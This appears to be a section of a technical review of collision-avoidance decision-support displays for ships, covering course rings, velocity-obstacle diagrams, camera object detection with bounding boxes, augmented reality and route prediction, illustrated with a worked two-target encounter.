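In a master's thesis, Grepne-Takle (2011) compared two danger displays with standard radar plotting on a full bridge simulator, using experienced Norwegian navy navigators and final-year cadets. The displays mainly shortened reaction time. The cadets benefited in both simple and congested traffic, while the experienced navigators benefited mainly in congested traffic. This suggests that experienced officers can work out safe courses around one or two ships without help, but not around many.

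### NAVDEC's coloured ring

NAVDEC, a decision-support system from the Maritime University of Szczecin in Poland, shows safe and unsafe courses on a ring beside the chart. *Presentation algorithm of possible collision solutions in a navigational decision support system* (Borkowski, 2014) describes the method. The software first finds the courses, up to four, that would pass a target at exactly the required distance. These courses divide the compass into sectors. The software then tests one course in each sector and accepts the sector if that course passes far enough from the target or if the closest approach has already happened.

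For A, the two limiting courses are 348° and 026°. The software would test 000°, which passes 0.35 miles from A, and reject the sector between the limits. It would then test 187°, which stays at least about six miles away, and accept all other courses. With several targets, it keeps only the courses that are acceptable for all of them. Dangerous courses appear in red, allowable ones in yellow and recommended ones in blue, although yellow means a warning elsewhere on the bridge.

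A combined ring does not show which ship causes each red sector. NAVDEC therefore draws a second ring for the target the navigator selects. In the worked encounter, selecting B would show that B alone blocks the courses from 026° to 049°. Van de Merwe's mock-ups include a similar indicator around own ship.

Borkowski tested the ring aboard the motor vessel *Nawigator XXI*, on the channel between Szczecin and Świnoujście and in the south-western Baltic. In one encounter, three other ships had the right of way. *Nawigator XXI* did not make the recommended manoeuvre, and seven minutes later the ranges of allowable courses had narrowed. *Implementation of Decision Support System on m/f Wolin* (Wołejsza, 2015) reports further verification aboard a ferry. *Decision Support in Collision Situations at Sea* (Pietrzykowski, Wołejsza and Borkowski, 2016) summarises successful tests in the laboratory,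 on a motor ferry and on a sailing ship.

NAVDEC has been tested more on live ship data, which is a harder test than a simulation, than most of these displays. Borkowski's trial checked whether the system found acceptable courses, but it did not compare officers with and without the ring.

### Proposing a manoeuvre and having it checked

*A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) raises a concern about systems that offer only one route. An operator who rejects that route has to analyse the whole encounter again to find another.

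One study compared 14 types of algorithm by what each can give the operator: a safe manoeuvre, the best manoeuvre, several to choose from, a region of safe ones, or all the unsafe regions. Only the velocity obstacle fully provides all five. The unsafe regions are particularly useful because the software can check any manoeuvre against them, including one it had not already evaluated.

Their display is a course-speed diagram with changes of heading along the bottom and changes of speed up the side. Unsafe combinations are red, the rest is blank, and an asterisk marks the system's choice. The system carries out that choice unless the operator selects another point. In the worked encounter, selecting 030° at 12 knots would trigger an alarm. To give B more room, the operator could select 070°, which the system would accept.

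The automatic mode ignores the COLREGs and looks for the smallest change, penalising changes of speed much more heavily than changes of course. In a simulated crossing, own ship headed north and the target south-west, both at 10 knots. Own ship had to give way, and the system chose a port turn, which Huang and colleagues say the rules do not allow there. When they entered a starboard turn instead, the system followed it and did not go back to port. In the worked encounter, a system built this way would probably choose 347°, across A's bow.

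Huang and colleagues deliberately leave it to the operator to apply the COLREGs. They argue that the rules do not list every proper action and that judging an encounter takes a navigator's experience. This argument is fair for an advisory system, but much weaker for a system that turns the ship unless someone stops it.

The automatic mode can also miss safe manoeuvres because it simplifies its search by treating some safe combinations of course and speed as unsafe. In an extreme case, it may find no safe manoeuvre even though the diagram still shows one. This is a good reason to show the operator the whole diagram and not just the asterisk.

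The tests were Matlab simulations using a model of an 88-metre ship and a required distance of 0.2 miles. In a further test, several ships in automatic mode headed for the same point, and all stayed more than the required distance apart. The simulated ships sometimes swung back and forth between courses, which could confuse other traffic. Huang and colleagues reduced the swinging by controlling the ship's actual direction of travel instead of its heading, but did not eliminate it. They reported no trials with navigators, so it is unknown whether officers would read the diagram correctly or notice the port turn in time.

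### Where a clear course can mislead

A basic velocity obstacle assumes that each target holds its course and speed. Suppose own ship has chosen 050° and A immediately turns 30° to port on its way to a pilot station. A's blocked sector shifts to 018° to 056°, and own ship will pass A at only 0.7 miles. The display will show the new sector only after the radar has detected the turn.

Huang, Chen and van Gelder (2019), in *Generalized velocity obstacle algorithm for preventing ship collisions at sea*, developed a version of the velocity obstacle algorithm that does not need a constant target velocity and allows for how own ship turns. This helps if the software has a good prediction of A's route, which A could transmit. No algorithm can allow for a turn that nobody predicted, so a margin is still worthwhile. On 060°, own ship would clear A by 1.2 miles even after the unexpected turn.

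A missing target is more serious. If the system has no track for B, the courses from 026° to 049° appear safe, and the system will approve 030° if the operator asks about it. Target colours never mark the course towards B as safe. Designers can reduce the risk by leaving courses with no detected conflict blank, as Huang and colleagues do, instead of colouring them green. Shallow water needs similar care, and in 1972 Tiblin discussed how to add underwater hazards to Sperry's display.

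The COLREGs are harder to show on a map. The basic map treats 347° and 050° alike, although one crosses ahead of A and the other passes astern. NAVDEC includes the rules in its calculation and recommends courses that comply with them. But if a display uses red both for courses that lead to a collision and for courses that break a rule, the operator cannot tell which problem applies. This matters because in an emergency, a turn that the rules normally discourage may be the only way to avoid a collision. Hatching the courses that break a rule and reserving solid red for those that pass too close would show the difference.

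Officers also have to get used to looking at possible courses instead of ships when they use these maps. The officers on *Ranger* learned the system on the job without formal training, but they mostly used the vectors that they already knew. Juszkiewicz observes that even vectors take longer to interpret in difficult waters and can cause problems for less experienced navigators, which fits the larger benefit that Grepne-Takle found among cadets. A sensible way to introduce a map is to keep the vectors on the screen beside it, so that officers can check the map against a display they know.

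## Bounding boxes around detected objects

Bounding boxes show the operator what the system has detected. A map of unsafe courses leaves out any ship that the system has not detected, and the operator cannot tell from the map that a ship is missing.

In computer vision, a bounding box is an upright rectangle that just encloses an object in an image. Four numbers define it: the column and row of one corner, the width and the height. On a ship, the software draws the box over the live camera picture, usually with a label such as "ship" or "buoy". Designers also use the term for a marker around a target on a radar screen or chart. This marker shows the tracked target's position and normally has a fixed size, so a tanker and a dinghy get the same square.

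The two uses differ most when the system misses an object. If it misses B, the operator can still see the boat in the camera picture, but without a box. On a radar screen, B may appear as an echo with no marker. A chart doesn't show B, because it contains only what the software puts there.

### From image to box

In *Electronic Outlook*, Blanke, Hansen and colleagues (2019) describe a camera look-out they built for the Danish Maritime Authority and tested on ferries. They started with a neural network already trained to recognise everyday objects in photographs. To train it to recognise objects at sea, they hand-labelled 517 images containing 600 buoys and 639 ships, and kept 111 of the images for testing. They rotated, mirrored and cropped the rest to produce about 34,500 training images.

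A detector is a neural network that takes in one camera frame and draws boxes around possible objects. Each box comes with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1, which reflects how closely that patch of the image resembles the ships or buoys in the training images. The score does not measure danger, so a distant buoy can score 0.9 while a kayak dead ahead scores 0.2. Operators also can't assume that nine in ten boxes scored 0.9 are correct unless someone has checked.

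The detector often proposes several boxes for one ship, so the software keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any that overlap it heavily. Overlap is usually measured as the area two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. Researchers also use this measure to evaluate detectors, often counting a box as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn one is at least 0.5. This threshold is stricter for small objects. A box 40 pixels wide that is 10 pixels too far to the left still has an overlap of 0.6. A box 4 pixels wide that is 2 pixels too far to the left has an overlap of only 0.33, so the object is counted as missed, even though an operator would still find the box useful.

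Blanke and colleagues report a mean average precision of about 63%, a standard score that combines missed objects and false boxes over many thresholds. Their counts are easier to interpret. The detector found all 47 nearby buoys and all 83 nearby ships, but only about a third of the distant buoys and two thirds of the distant ships. It also reported 6 buoys and 34 ships that did not exist, most of them distant land or clouds. A person judged by eye which objects counted as near, so the results do not give a detection range in miles. Cane, in a thesis on maritime surveillance, adds that the link between detection scores in images and tracking performance at sea is "not trivial".

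Distant boats are harder to detect because they cover fewer pixels. Suppose own ship has a camera whose image is 2,560 pixels wide and covers the sea from dead ahead to 55° on the starboard side, and B is a boat 10 metres long and 4 metres high. At 3.9 miles, B is three or four pixels wide and one or two high. The Danish detector became reliable when a boat covered about 400 to 500 pixels in total, and B would cover that many at roughly 0.4 miles. If own ship had turned to 030°, the box around B would appear about a minute and a half before the closest approach.

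A longer lens helps a great deal. With a 5° view, B would cover about 650 pixels at the original distance, but the camera would have to be pointed at B. Methods designed for tiny objects also help, and Blanke and colleagues mention one that detected an inflatable boat from five pixels.

### Choosing the confidence threshold

The software draws a box only if its confidence score is above a threshold. In an invented example, one frame contains five real objects: vessel A (0.97), a buoy (0.88), a yacht (0.71), vessel B (0.44) and a kayak (0.22). The detector also proposes six boxes that contain no vessel or buoy: a cloud (0.62), a headland (0.40) and four patches of glare (0.31, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.24).

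| Threshold | Boxes drawn | Real objects boxed | Real objects missed | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | A, buoy | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | A, buoy, yacht | 2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 7 | A, buoy, yacht, B | 1 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 11 | All five | 0 | 6 |

No threshold separates the real objects from the false ones, because the cloud scores higher than B, a real object. Separating them requires a better detector or more information.

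A missed boat may lead to a collision, while a false box takes the operator only a glance to check, which favours a low threshold. But an operator who finds that six out of eleven boxes are empty will probably stop checking them. One compromise is to show full boxes above 0.5 and faint corner marks between 0.2 and 0.5. B would then get a faint mark, whereas a single threshold of 0.5 would leave it unmarked even though the detector had found it.

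Following objects from frame to frame also helps. Suppose B's score passes the threshold in 60% of frames and a patch of glare passes in 20%. If the software draws a box only when an object passes in at least three of the last five frames, B gets a box about 68% of the time and the glare about 6%, provided the frames are independent. Often they aren't, because a cloud that looks like a sail in one frame usually looks like one in the next. Tracking therefore removes flickering errors much better than steady ones. For clouds, Blanke and colleagues suggest finding the horizon and ignoring detections above it.

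Tracking software also keeps a box on screen for a while after the detector loses the object, moving the box along the object's predicted path. This stops boxes blinking on and off when a boat dips behind a wave, but a box can then surround empty water.

### Matching boxes with radar and AIS

A single camera measures bearing well but is poor at measuring distance. The software can estimate distance from how far the object's waterline lies below the horizon. If own ship's camera is 20 metres above the water, B's waterline is about two pixels below the horizon at the start of the encounter. A one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by more than half a mile, which makes any CPA calculated from it almost worthless.

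The software therefore tries to match each box with a radar or AIS track on about the same bearing, and takes the distance from the track. *Experimental validation of camera-based maritime collision avoidance for autonomous urban passenger ferries* (Helgesen, Thyri and colleagues, 2023) investigates using cameras for the tracking itself, which is usually done with radar and lidar. City ferries meet other boats at short range, where a boat covers far more pixels in the camera image.

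In the worked encounter, the system could match a box to the wrong track. If own ship holds its course, A and B will be on the same bearing, 050°, after about seven minutes, with B 2.9 miles away and A behind it at 4.1 miles. If the system has a track for A but none for B, it may attach A's name and distance to the box around B. The operator would see a boxed, labelled boat and have no reason to suspect that B was missing from the calculation.

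In *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation*, Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues (2026) treat matching as a separate source of uncertainty. They also note that glare and shadow affect cameras, that radar suffers from clutter and has limited detail at short range, and that AIS reports arrive late.

### What a box leaves out

A box on a camera picture means that the detector found something that looked enough like a ship or a buoy. It does not show whether the object is dangerous. A dangerous ship and a harmless buoy get the same rectangle unless the designer adds a risk colour or prints the closest point of approach (CPA) beside it.

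More seriously, the box does not show whether the system accounted for the object when it planned the manoeuvre. The detector may have found B in the camera picture while the route planner works only from radar and AIS tracks. The operator would then see a box around B and a proposed turn to 030°, and could reasonably assume that the system had checked the distance to B and found it acceptable. The box would then make bad advice more convincing.

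A designer can avoid this by drawing dashed boxes around objects that only the camera has detected and solid boxes around objects that the planner has taken into account. Navigators have asked for this information. The operator would see a dashed box around B, know that the planner had not taken it into account, and reject 030°.

### Objects without a box

The hardest case is an object with no box at all. Empty water has no box either, so the operator has to notice the boat first and then notice that the box is missing. There are several possible reasons for a missing box:

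- The object is too small or too far away for the detector.
- The detector found it, but its score was below the threshold.
- It does not look like anything in the training images. A detector that has learned only ships and buoys may ignore a drifting container.
- It is outside the camera's view or behind something else.
- Glare, rain or darkness has spoiled the picture.

The software cannot report the first and third of these, but it can help with the rest. It can show faint marks for low scores, shade the part of the chart that no camera covers, and monitor its sensors. Kondratyev and colleagues tested a system that monitors its sensors in 40 runs in confined waters, 16 of them with deliberately degraded sensors. The system detected a fault in about three seconds on average, and reduced the automation's authority when the measurements became unreliable. On a bridge, a warning that glare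 has blinded the starboard camera would help the officer understand that an empty picture from that camera does not mean the water is clear.

*A Decision Support Framework for Collision Avoidance of Unmanned Maritime Vehicles* (Abu-Tair and Naeem, 2013) describes an early system for displaying objects outside the camera's view. It used a high-definition video camera and a laser range sensor on a mount that could turn and tilt. The software put boxes around vessels the camera detected, estimated their movements, and plotted them on a radar-like display, along with recommended actions that followed the rules of the road. When an object left the sensors' view, the red question mark described earlier showed its predicted position.

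The question mark is a good idea because it separates a current observation from a guess, but the guess becomes less accurate with time. A ship doing 12 knots covers a fifth of a nautical mile every minute, so if it leaves the camera's view and turns, it could be anywhere within a nautical mile of its last known position after five minutes. Printing the age of the last observation beside the question mark, or drawing a circle that grows, would show this. Abu-Tair and Naeem tested the system in virtual environments and found that it could detect several moving obstacles. Their method does not help with objects that the sensors never detected.

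Since no display can mark every object, operators also need an unobstructed view. A button that hides all the boxes lets them search the picture without distraction, and if they could add a box by hand, they could tell the system about B. An operator ashore has only the camera picture, where B may be three pixels wide, and can't pick up binoculars as an officer on the bridge can.

### Comparing the detector with the navigator

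Blanke and colleagues also compared their detector with navigators on Danish ferries. The navigators wore eye-tracking glasses, which recorded a fixation whenever their eyes rested on something for at least a tenth of a second. The researchers later ran the detector on camera recordings from the same trips and compared when it first detected an object with when the navigator first fixated on it.

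The detector picked up objects an average of 24 seconds before the navigator looked at them, 30 seconds for ships and 11 for buoys. These averages somewhat overstate the detector's advantage. The differences had a standard deviation of 41 seconds, so if they followed the normal curve that the researchers fitted to them, the navigator was first in more than a quarter of cases. The comparison also includes only objects that both the detector and the navigator spotted, so objects the detector missed entirely do not lower its average. And the navigator may have known about a ship from the radar or from experience before looking straight at it. The glasses could not show which target on a radar screen the navigator was looking at.

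Most of these observations came in the 200 seconds before the ferry passed the object, which is normal in narrow waters but very late for a cargo ship at sea. The study supports using a detector as an extra look-out, particularly while the officer is busy. The navigators never saw bounding boxes, so the study does not measure whether boxes help.

In the study, a thermal camera also picked up several vessels that were hard to see in colour images, and it worked as well at night as by day. But it cannot show the colours of navigation lights, so a display for night use needs both thermal and colour cameras.

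### Augmented reality on the bridge

If the boxes are on a monitor, the officer has to look away from the window to see them, and experienced officers value the view outside. Pupil Labs, which makes eye trackers, summarises a study in which experts spent 41% of their time looking outside and students only 18%. The sample was apparently nine recordings, only two of them from experienced navigators, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

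Augmented reality puts the marks over the real view instead, usually through a headset or glasses. In *A User Interface Design Framework for Augmented-Reality-Supported Maritime Navigation*, Nordby, Fauske and colleagues (2024) point out that augmented reality can reduce the time officers spend looking down. They also note that remote operations centres can add the same information to video from the ship.

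Butkiewicz and Stevens tested an augmented-reality overlay in virtual reality with 20 people, eight of them experienced boaters (*Evaluation of the effects of field-of-view in augmented reality for marine navigation*). Each person steered a boat around a course of 98 buoys in about 25 minutes. They had only an electronic chart for one part of the course. For the other three parts, the overlay also showed a yellow symbol over the next buoy and a red line leading to it, in a field of view that was 43°, 52° or 78° wide. They spent about 6% of their time looking at the chart with the overlay and 14% without it.

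The experiment also included kayakers who came dangerously close and were not marked with a symbol. Participants missed them most often when using no overlay, presumably because they were looking at the chart. Marking some objects in augmented reality therefore did not make people worse overall at noticing others. Among the three overlays, participants missed the fewest kayakers with the narrowest, which forced them to turn their heads to find the next buoy, so they saw more kayakers on the way. Butkiewicz and Stevens suggest that people with a wider overlay found the buoy quickly and then kept looking at it. Participants who searched the scene for longer than average missed half as many kayakers as the others.

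People spent only 5% to 6% of their time looking at other ships, with or without the overlay. The overlay's symbols marked where to go, though, rather than what to avoid. Boxes around traffic would draw more attention to the boxed ships, but might affect attention to unboxed ships differently.

In other experiments, participants spent more time looking out, but the gains in awareness were less clear. The thesis *AR me hearties* describes a simulator study in which 17 participants spent a little over a third as much time looking down with augmented reality as without it. Their situation awareness scores rose by 14%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They strongly preferred the overlay, but worried that it could clutter the view and that navigators might trust it too much.

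The largest study is *Impacts of Wearable Augmented Reality Displays on operator performance, Situation Awareness* (Rowen, Grabowski and colleagues, 2019). In a full bridge simulator, 211 licensed masters, mates and pilots took a container ship through New York harbour for half an hour. 140 of them wore Google Glass, which showed text such as heading, speed, CPA and TCPA. They kept closer to the planned track than the rest and scored better on the first two levels of situation awareness, but took about half a second longer to answer requests for information, a delay that hardly matters on a ship.

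Threat avoidance, which the researchers measured by how close the ship came to another vessel, did not change. This is the most important result for collision avoidance. The glasses did not mark the ships outside, so the study is better evidence about keeping the figures within easy view than about bounding boxes.

Detected objects can also be marked without a headset. Petermann built a two-metre aluminium ring with two rows of LEDs that shows traffic, buoys, lighthouses, land and shallow water in poor visibility. Twelve navigation students tried it in a bridge simulator, and it substantially improved their situation awareness. A light on the ring gives roughly the same information as a bounding box, that there is something in that direction, without covering any of the view.

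None of these experiments put boxes around most of the ships and left one out, which is the situation with B. The closest evidence comes from other fields. In military experiments with helmet-mounted displays, cues helped people find the targets they expected but, to a lesser extent, made them more likely to miss small targets that had no cue. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 people search for one object among 48 in a room, using an augmented-reality headset with cues that were sometimes wrong. As the title indicates, the cues helped but could be too persuasive.

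The effect may be weaker at sea, where a ship's officer has minutes to search rather than the seconds these participants had. But a watch lasts for hours, and an officer who has seen the system box every ship since midnight has less and less reason to look for one without a box. A fairly simple experiment would settle this. Officers would stand a long simulated watch with an accurate detector that eventually fails to box a small boat near the recommended course. Researchers would then compare how quickly these officers and officers without boxes noticed the boat.

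### Camera products

Companies already sell this technology. SEA.AI, which makes camera systems for yachts and ships, explains in *What is Maritime AI Object Detection* that it trains on images with boxes and class labels, and keeps separate sets of images for adjusting the model and for the final test. The Danish researchers traced the outline of each object instead of using boxes. In Yachting's *Optical-Based Collision-Avoidance Tech*, SEA.AI's chief technical officer says that its database contains more than 20 million objects. The Danish study had 1,239. The extra training data should make the detector much better, especially for unusual objects, but the size of the database doesn't show how many boats the system misses.

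MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite* (2026) reports that SEA.AI agreed in August to add its technology to a navigation system from Anschütz, a maker of bridge equipment. The combined system should recognise vessels, buoys, floating debris and people in the water, including small objects that radar and AIS miss. Design and testing were only beginning then. If the detections reach the software that plans avoiding manoeuvres, it could take account of objects that were previously untracked, which would be a bigger improvement than showing a box on a separate screen.

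Orca AI sells a digital watchkeeper called SeaPod that detects and tracks hazards. *Orca AI brings a sharper eye to berthing* (Bylett, 2026) describes an addition called BerthView, which the company launched in October with the shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries. BerthView combines several cameras into a view of the ship from above and draws distance markers and safety boundaries on it. In a harbour this probably works better than boxes, because the officer already knows the quay is there and needs to know how far away it is.

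ABB's *Electronic lookout for increased ship safety* reports that, in the company's own test in clear weather, its camera system could detect a small pleasure craft at 6.8 kilometres (3.7 nautical miles), compared with the 5.8 kilometres ABB would have expected with the conventional approach. In the worked encounter, own ship would come within that distance of B in a little over a minute, early enough to choose 060° instead of 030°. The detection distance could be much shorter on a hazy day or in a rough sea.

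A detection distance is also incomplete without the number of false boxes, because a maker can increase the distance by lowering the threshold. Buyers should ask for the share of small boats detected at each distance and the number of false boxes per hour, both measured at the same setting.

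## Route displays and predicted movement

Many systems draw the proposed manoeuvre, which bounding boxes cannot show, as a line on the electronic chart. NAVDEC does this in addition to its ring of courses. The operator can easily see where own ship would go, but judging whether the route is safe is harder because the other ships will have moved by the time own ship reaches each part of it.

### What a drawn manoeuvre contains

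A drawn manoeuvre is a short voyage plan made up of waypoints, where the ship changes course, and straight legs between them. Each leg has a course and a speed, and each waypoint has a turning radius, because ships turn in an arc. The last leg brings the ship back to its original track.

In the worked encounter, a complete route starting with the turn to 060° might have four waypoints. The times assume instant turns and a steady 12 knots.

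| Waypoint | Position relative to the start | Time | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the start | 0 min | Turn to 060° |
| 2 | 3.5 miles east, 2.0 north | 20 min | Turn to 000° |
| 3 | 3.5 miles east, 4.0 north | 30 min | Turn to 330° |
| 4 | On the original track, 10.0 north | 65 min | Resume 000° |

Own ship passes A at 2.7 miles and B at 1.3 miles, and rejoins its track about 15 minutes late. The timing of the second turn matters as much as the first turn itself, because turning north after 16 minutes instead of 20 would bring own ship within 0.6 miles of B.

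A plain route line cannot show a change of speed. If the system proposed that a ship heading into danger at 12 knots slow to 6 knots on the same course, it would draw the same line for both speeds. The display therefore has to give the speed in figures or add time marks to the line.

*Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) studied Wärtsilä's Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM) system, which suggests changes of course or speed and draws them on a chart. AIM also checks a corridor extending 0.1 miles on each side of the route for charted dangers such as shallow water. The corridor is unrelated to the distance from other ships, so a display that shows it should make clear that it is not a safety margin around traffic.

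### What a still picture leaves out

The four-waypoint route crosses A's track at waypoint 3, about a mile west of A's present position. A is heading west and passes that point after 5 minutes. Own ship gets there after 30 minutes, so it passes well astern. On a still picture, however, own ship seems to be about to cross a mile ahead of A's bow.

An operator can work this out from the speeds and distances, but it takes time, and the picture encourages the wrong answer.

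A route that starts with no change can be just as puzzling. When AIM advised a stand-on vessel in the Wärtsilä study, it proposed holding course and speed for at least 15 minutes and only then turning, in case the give-way vessels did nothing. The navigators seem to have struggled with this because they did not expect a suggestion and thought a stand-on vessel only had to keep going.

### How navigators read a bare route

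Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, tested how well navigators understand a route when given no explanation. Their seven participants were final-year deck officer students with at least two years' experience at sea.

The researchers told the students they were in a remote operations centre, in charge of eight ships that an AI was steering. They knew the ships' positions but could not follow each one in detail. The AI raised a red flag when its intention needed verifying, and the student went to that ship's bridge, a full simulator with a 120-degree view, radar and two ECDIS screens. One ECDIS showed the proposed route as a dotted red line. The student then had at least 60 seconds before the ship had to manoeuvre. The autopilot followed the route unless the student intervened, so doing nothing meant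 accepting the advice.

The students did not know that the AI was a mock-up. An experienced navigator had planned all the routes in advance. Each student completed eight scenarios based on real traffic in a fjord in western Norway. In four of them, the route was deliberately suboptimal, though it would not have caused a collision.

Afterwards, the students answered each question by marking a point on a line, for example between "very bad" and "very good". The researchers converted the marks to percentages.

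| Question | Mean | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| How easy was it to understand the reasoning behind the suggestions? | 59% | 21% and 78% |
| How important is it to understand the reasoning? | 87% | 65% and 100% |
| How well did you understand how the system builds its picture of the situation? | 40% | 11% and 69% |
| How trustworthy was the system? | 58% | 32% and 71% |
| How comfortable would you be relying on it for critical decisions? | 44% | 16% and 75% |
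| How good was the overall experience? | 74% | 59% and 88% |

These are opinions, so the 59% does not mean that the students understood 59% of the decisions. Individual answers could also be far apart, with one student rating the system's reliability at 98% but their own understanding of how it builds its picture at 11%. Such high trust with so little understanding is worrying in someone who has to catch the system's mistakes.

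When the researchers asked whether any suggestions had been misleading, two students said no, although half the routes were suboptimal. Others said that the system should have started its manoeuvre sooner or pointed to one particular scenario. (The published answers add up to eight for seven people, so the exact split is unclear.)

In that scenario, two ships approached from starboard. The students thought the system would turn to port and pass ahead of both. The route instead passed astern of the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. The display showed the students a line and two ship symbols, but did not show that the first ship would be out of the way before own ship turned.

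Almost all of the interviewees brought up the two-ship scenario, and five of the seven said the system's reasoning was much harder to follow when it was dealing with more than one ship. With a single ship, they could usually work out the reasoning from the traffic and the COLREGs. The two-ship route was one of the suboptimal ones, though, so some of the confusion may have come from the odd plan rather than from the display.

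The students also described and drew the improvements they wanted:

- All seven wanted a trial function that would fast-forward the encounter to show the outcome of the manoeuvre. One proposal was an animation in two windows, one with the suggested manoeuvre and one with no action.
- Four wanted to know which COLREGs the system had applied and why it thought the manoeuvre was correct, including what type of ship the target was and which side of it own ship could see.
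- Three wanted the system to mark the ships that it had taken into account.
- Two wanted several manoeuvres in order of priority.

All seven also wanted to know how the system builds its picture of the situation. They still thought such a system would be helpful on board, and one called it "really helpful as a starting point".

The percentages are very rough because they come from seven students answering one question per topic. The researchers did not compare the bare route with a better display, and they reported opinions rather than how often the students followed the suboptimal routes. The misreading of the two-ship route is more useful than any of the averages because it shows designers a specific problem to fix.

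### Dots and ghost positions

The simplest fix is to mark time on the route. AIM draws its suggested route in dashes that each represent one minute, so the operator can see when own ship will reach each point. The operator also needs to know where the other ships will be then, so their predicted tracks need marks at the same times.

| Time | Own ship | A | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
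| 0 min | At the start | 4.5 miles east, 4.0 north | 6.0 miles | 3.9 miles |
| 5 min | 0.9 east, 0.5 north | 3.5 east, 4.0 north | 4.4 miles | 3.0 miles |
| 10 min | 1.7 east, 1.0 north | 2.5 east, 4.0 north | 3.1 miles | 2.2 miles |
| 20 min | 3.5 east, 2.0 north | 0.5 east, 4.0 north | 3.6 miles | 1.7 miles |
| 30 min | 3.5 east, 4.0 north | 1.5 west, 4.0 north | 5.0 miles | 1.5 miles |

If the display numbers the dots, the operator sees a 5 beside A's dot at the crossing point and a 30 beside own ship's, so own ship no longer appears to cross ahead of A.

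Numbered dots work well for two or three ships, but with ten ships, six dots each would add 60 marks to the chart. A designer could instead draw ghost positions, which are faint outlines of all the ships at one future moment, and let the operator choose the moment with a slider. A good default is the moment of closest approach to A, 14 minutes ahead, when A's ghost would be 2.7 miles north of own ship's. The ghosts need to look very different from real targets, or a hurried operator may try to avoid a ship that isn't there.

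Ship-handling software already uses outlines like these for own ship. An illustration from Port Technology (2019) shows the cruise ship *Royal Princess* with its predicted track drawn as a row of ship outlines, one for each of the next six minutes. In a harbour, the outlines, unlike a thin line, also show how much water the hull will sweep as it turns.

### Trial manoeuvres and animation

The students' most popular request resembles the trial manoeuvre function that many radars already have. The officer enters a course, a speed and a delay, and the radar calculates what would happen with every tracked target. The International Maritime Organization's *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment* requires the function on large ships. The simulation must allow for how own ship handles, include a countdown to the manoeuvre, and be clearly identifiable as a simulation. The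 radar must also keep tracking the real targets and showing their actual data. Some radars play the trial as a speeded-up sequence, while others can also jump straight to the final positions.

In the worked encounter, an officer who thinks 060° is excessive could try 030° and see B come inside the one-mile limit. A trial can also reveal a target that the collision avoidance system is not tracking, such as B, because the radar may still be tracking it.

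The drawback is that this takes time. *OICNW 3 2J*, an American assessment for watch officers, allows a student one minute to find a course that clears at least ten targets and another minute to find a safe speed. The students in the Norwegian experiment could count on only one minute, in which they also had to look around and decide.

Trial results also depend on the ship data entered. According to a radar manual, *Operation of Trial Maneuvering Function*, if the deceleration setting is zero, the radar calculates as if the ship changes speed instantly. In the worked encounter, it would then show the officer that slowing to 6 knots clears A by a comfortable 1.6 miles. If own ship actually loses half a knot per minute, it needs 12 minutes to slow down and clears A by just over a mile.

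The operator does not have to enter anything to see an animation of the system's own proposal. AIM has a "play ahead" function that moves own ship along the suggested route while the targets keep their present course and speed. The 19 Swedish navigators who tried AIM in a simulator saw it mainly as an advisory tool for visualising how traffic could develop. Weber and colleagues say most navigators find this difficult to do in their heads. In the interviews, the navigators valued play ahead more than anything else in the system.

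At 60 times normal speed, the first 30 minutes of the route would take 30 seconds to watch. That is acceptable if the operator has four minutes to decide, but too long if they have only one minute. A slider is faster because the operator can go straight to the moment that looks dangerous.

The two-window animation would show that own ship must act, because A passes at 0.35 miles in the window with no action. It would not show why 030° is too small a turn, but a second window with the operator's preferred course would.

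### Predicting own ship's turn

Own ship's movement also needs predicting. *Manoeuvring Prediction for Safe and Efficient Ship Handling in Training* (Benedict, Baldauf and Kirchhoff, 2025) compares three methods. A speed vector is a straight line in the direction the ship is moving now. A static path prediction also uses the present rate of turn, so it draws a curve. A dynamic prediction uses a model of the ship to calculate how it will respond to rudder and engine orders.

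The difference is greatest just after a turn begins. The rudder has moved, but the ship has hardly started to swing, so the first two methods still draw a line straight ahead. The curve then keeps shifting until the rate of turn is steady. An operator who has just accepted 060° might see a line pointing north and think that the autopilot has not followed the order. A dynamic prediction shows the turn immediately. Benedict and colleagues' software can simulate up to 20 minutes of movement in one second, so computing time is not an obstacle, but the software needs an accurate model of the ship.

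A ship takes time to turn, which reduces the safety margin, and a route drawn with sharp corners does not show this reduction. If own ship turns with a radius of half a mile, it ends up on almost the same line as if it had continued north for another 1.4 minutes and then turned instantly. It passes B at 1.4 miles instead of 1.7, and the window for accepting 060° shrinks from just under four minutes to about two and a half.

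Some older evidence suggests that showing a ship's limits helps. In a simulator study by van Breda (2000), 12 participants took a medium-sized vessel across a traffic separation scheme, where ships follow one-way lanes. They anticipated better and navigated significantly better when the display showed the predicted boundaries of safe manoeuvring as well as ordinary radar plotting. The study supports predictive displays in general, but it did not test routes proposed by an automatic system.

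### What the other ships might do

Dots, ghosts and animations usually show where each target would be if it held its course and speed. People are not very good at predicting what other ships will do either. In the AIM study, three navigators at a time steered three ships in the same simulated encounter, and each predicted what the other two would do. Of 109 predictions, 42 were wrong. These errors mattered less than their number suggests, because the navigators abandoned their initial plan in only 7 of 58 cases.

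A display can show uncertainty as a band that widens along a target's predicted track. Suppose the system estimates A's speed to within 1 knot and its course to within 3°. After 15 minutes, A could be a quarter of a mile ahead of or behind its predicted position, and about 0.16 miles to either side. After 30 minutes, these distances double. If own ship turns to 060°, A passes at 2.7 miles, so the band makes no difference. On 030°, the predicted passing distance is 1.2 miles, and it falls to under 1.1 if A is making 11 knots.

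The band should also widen when own ship turns. The IMO radar standard allows three minutes of tracking before a radar has to predict a target's motion, and warns that accuracy may drop significantly while either ship is manoeuvring. The predictions are therefore least reliable during the turn, when an operator wants to check that it is working.

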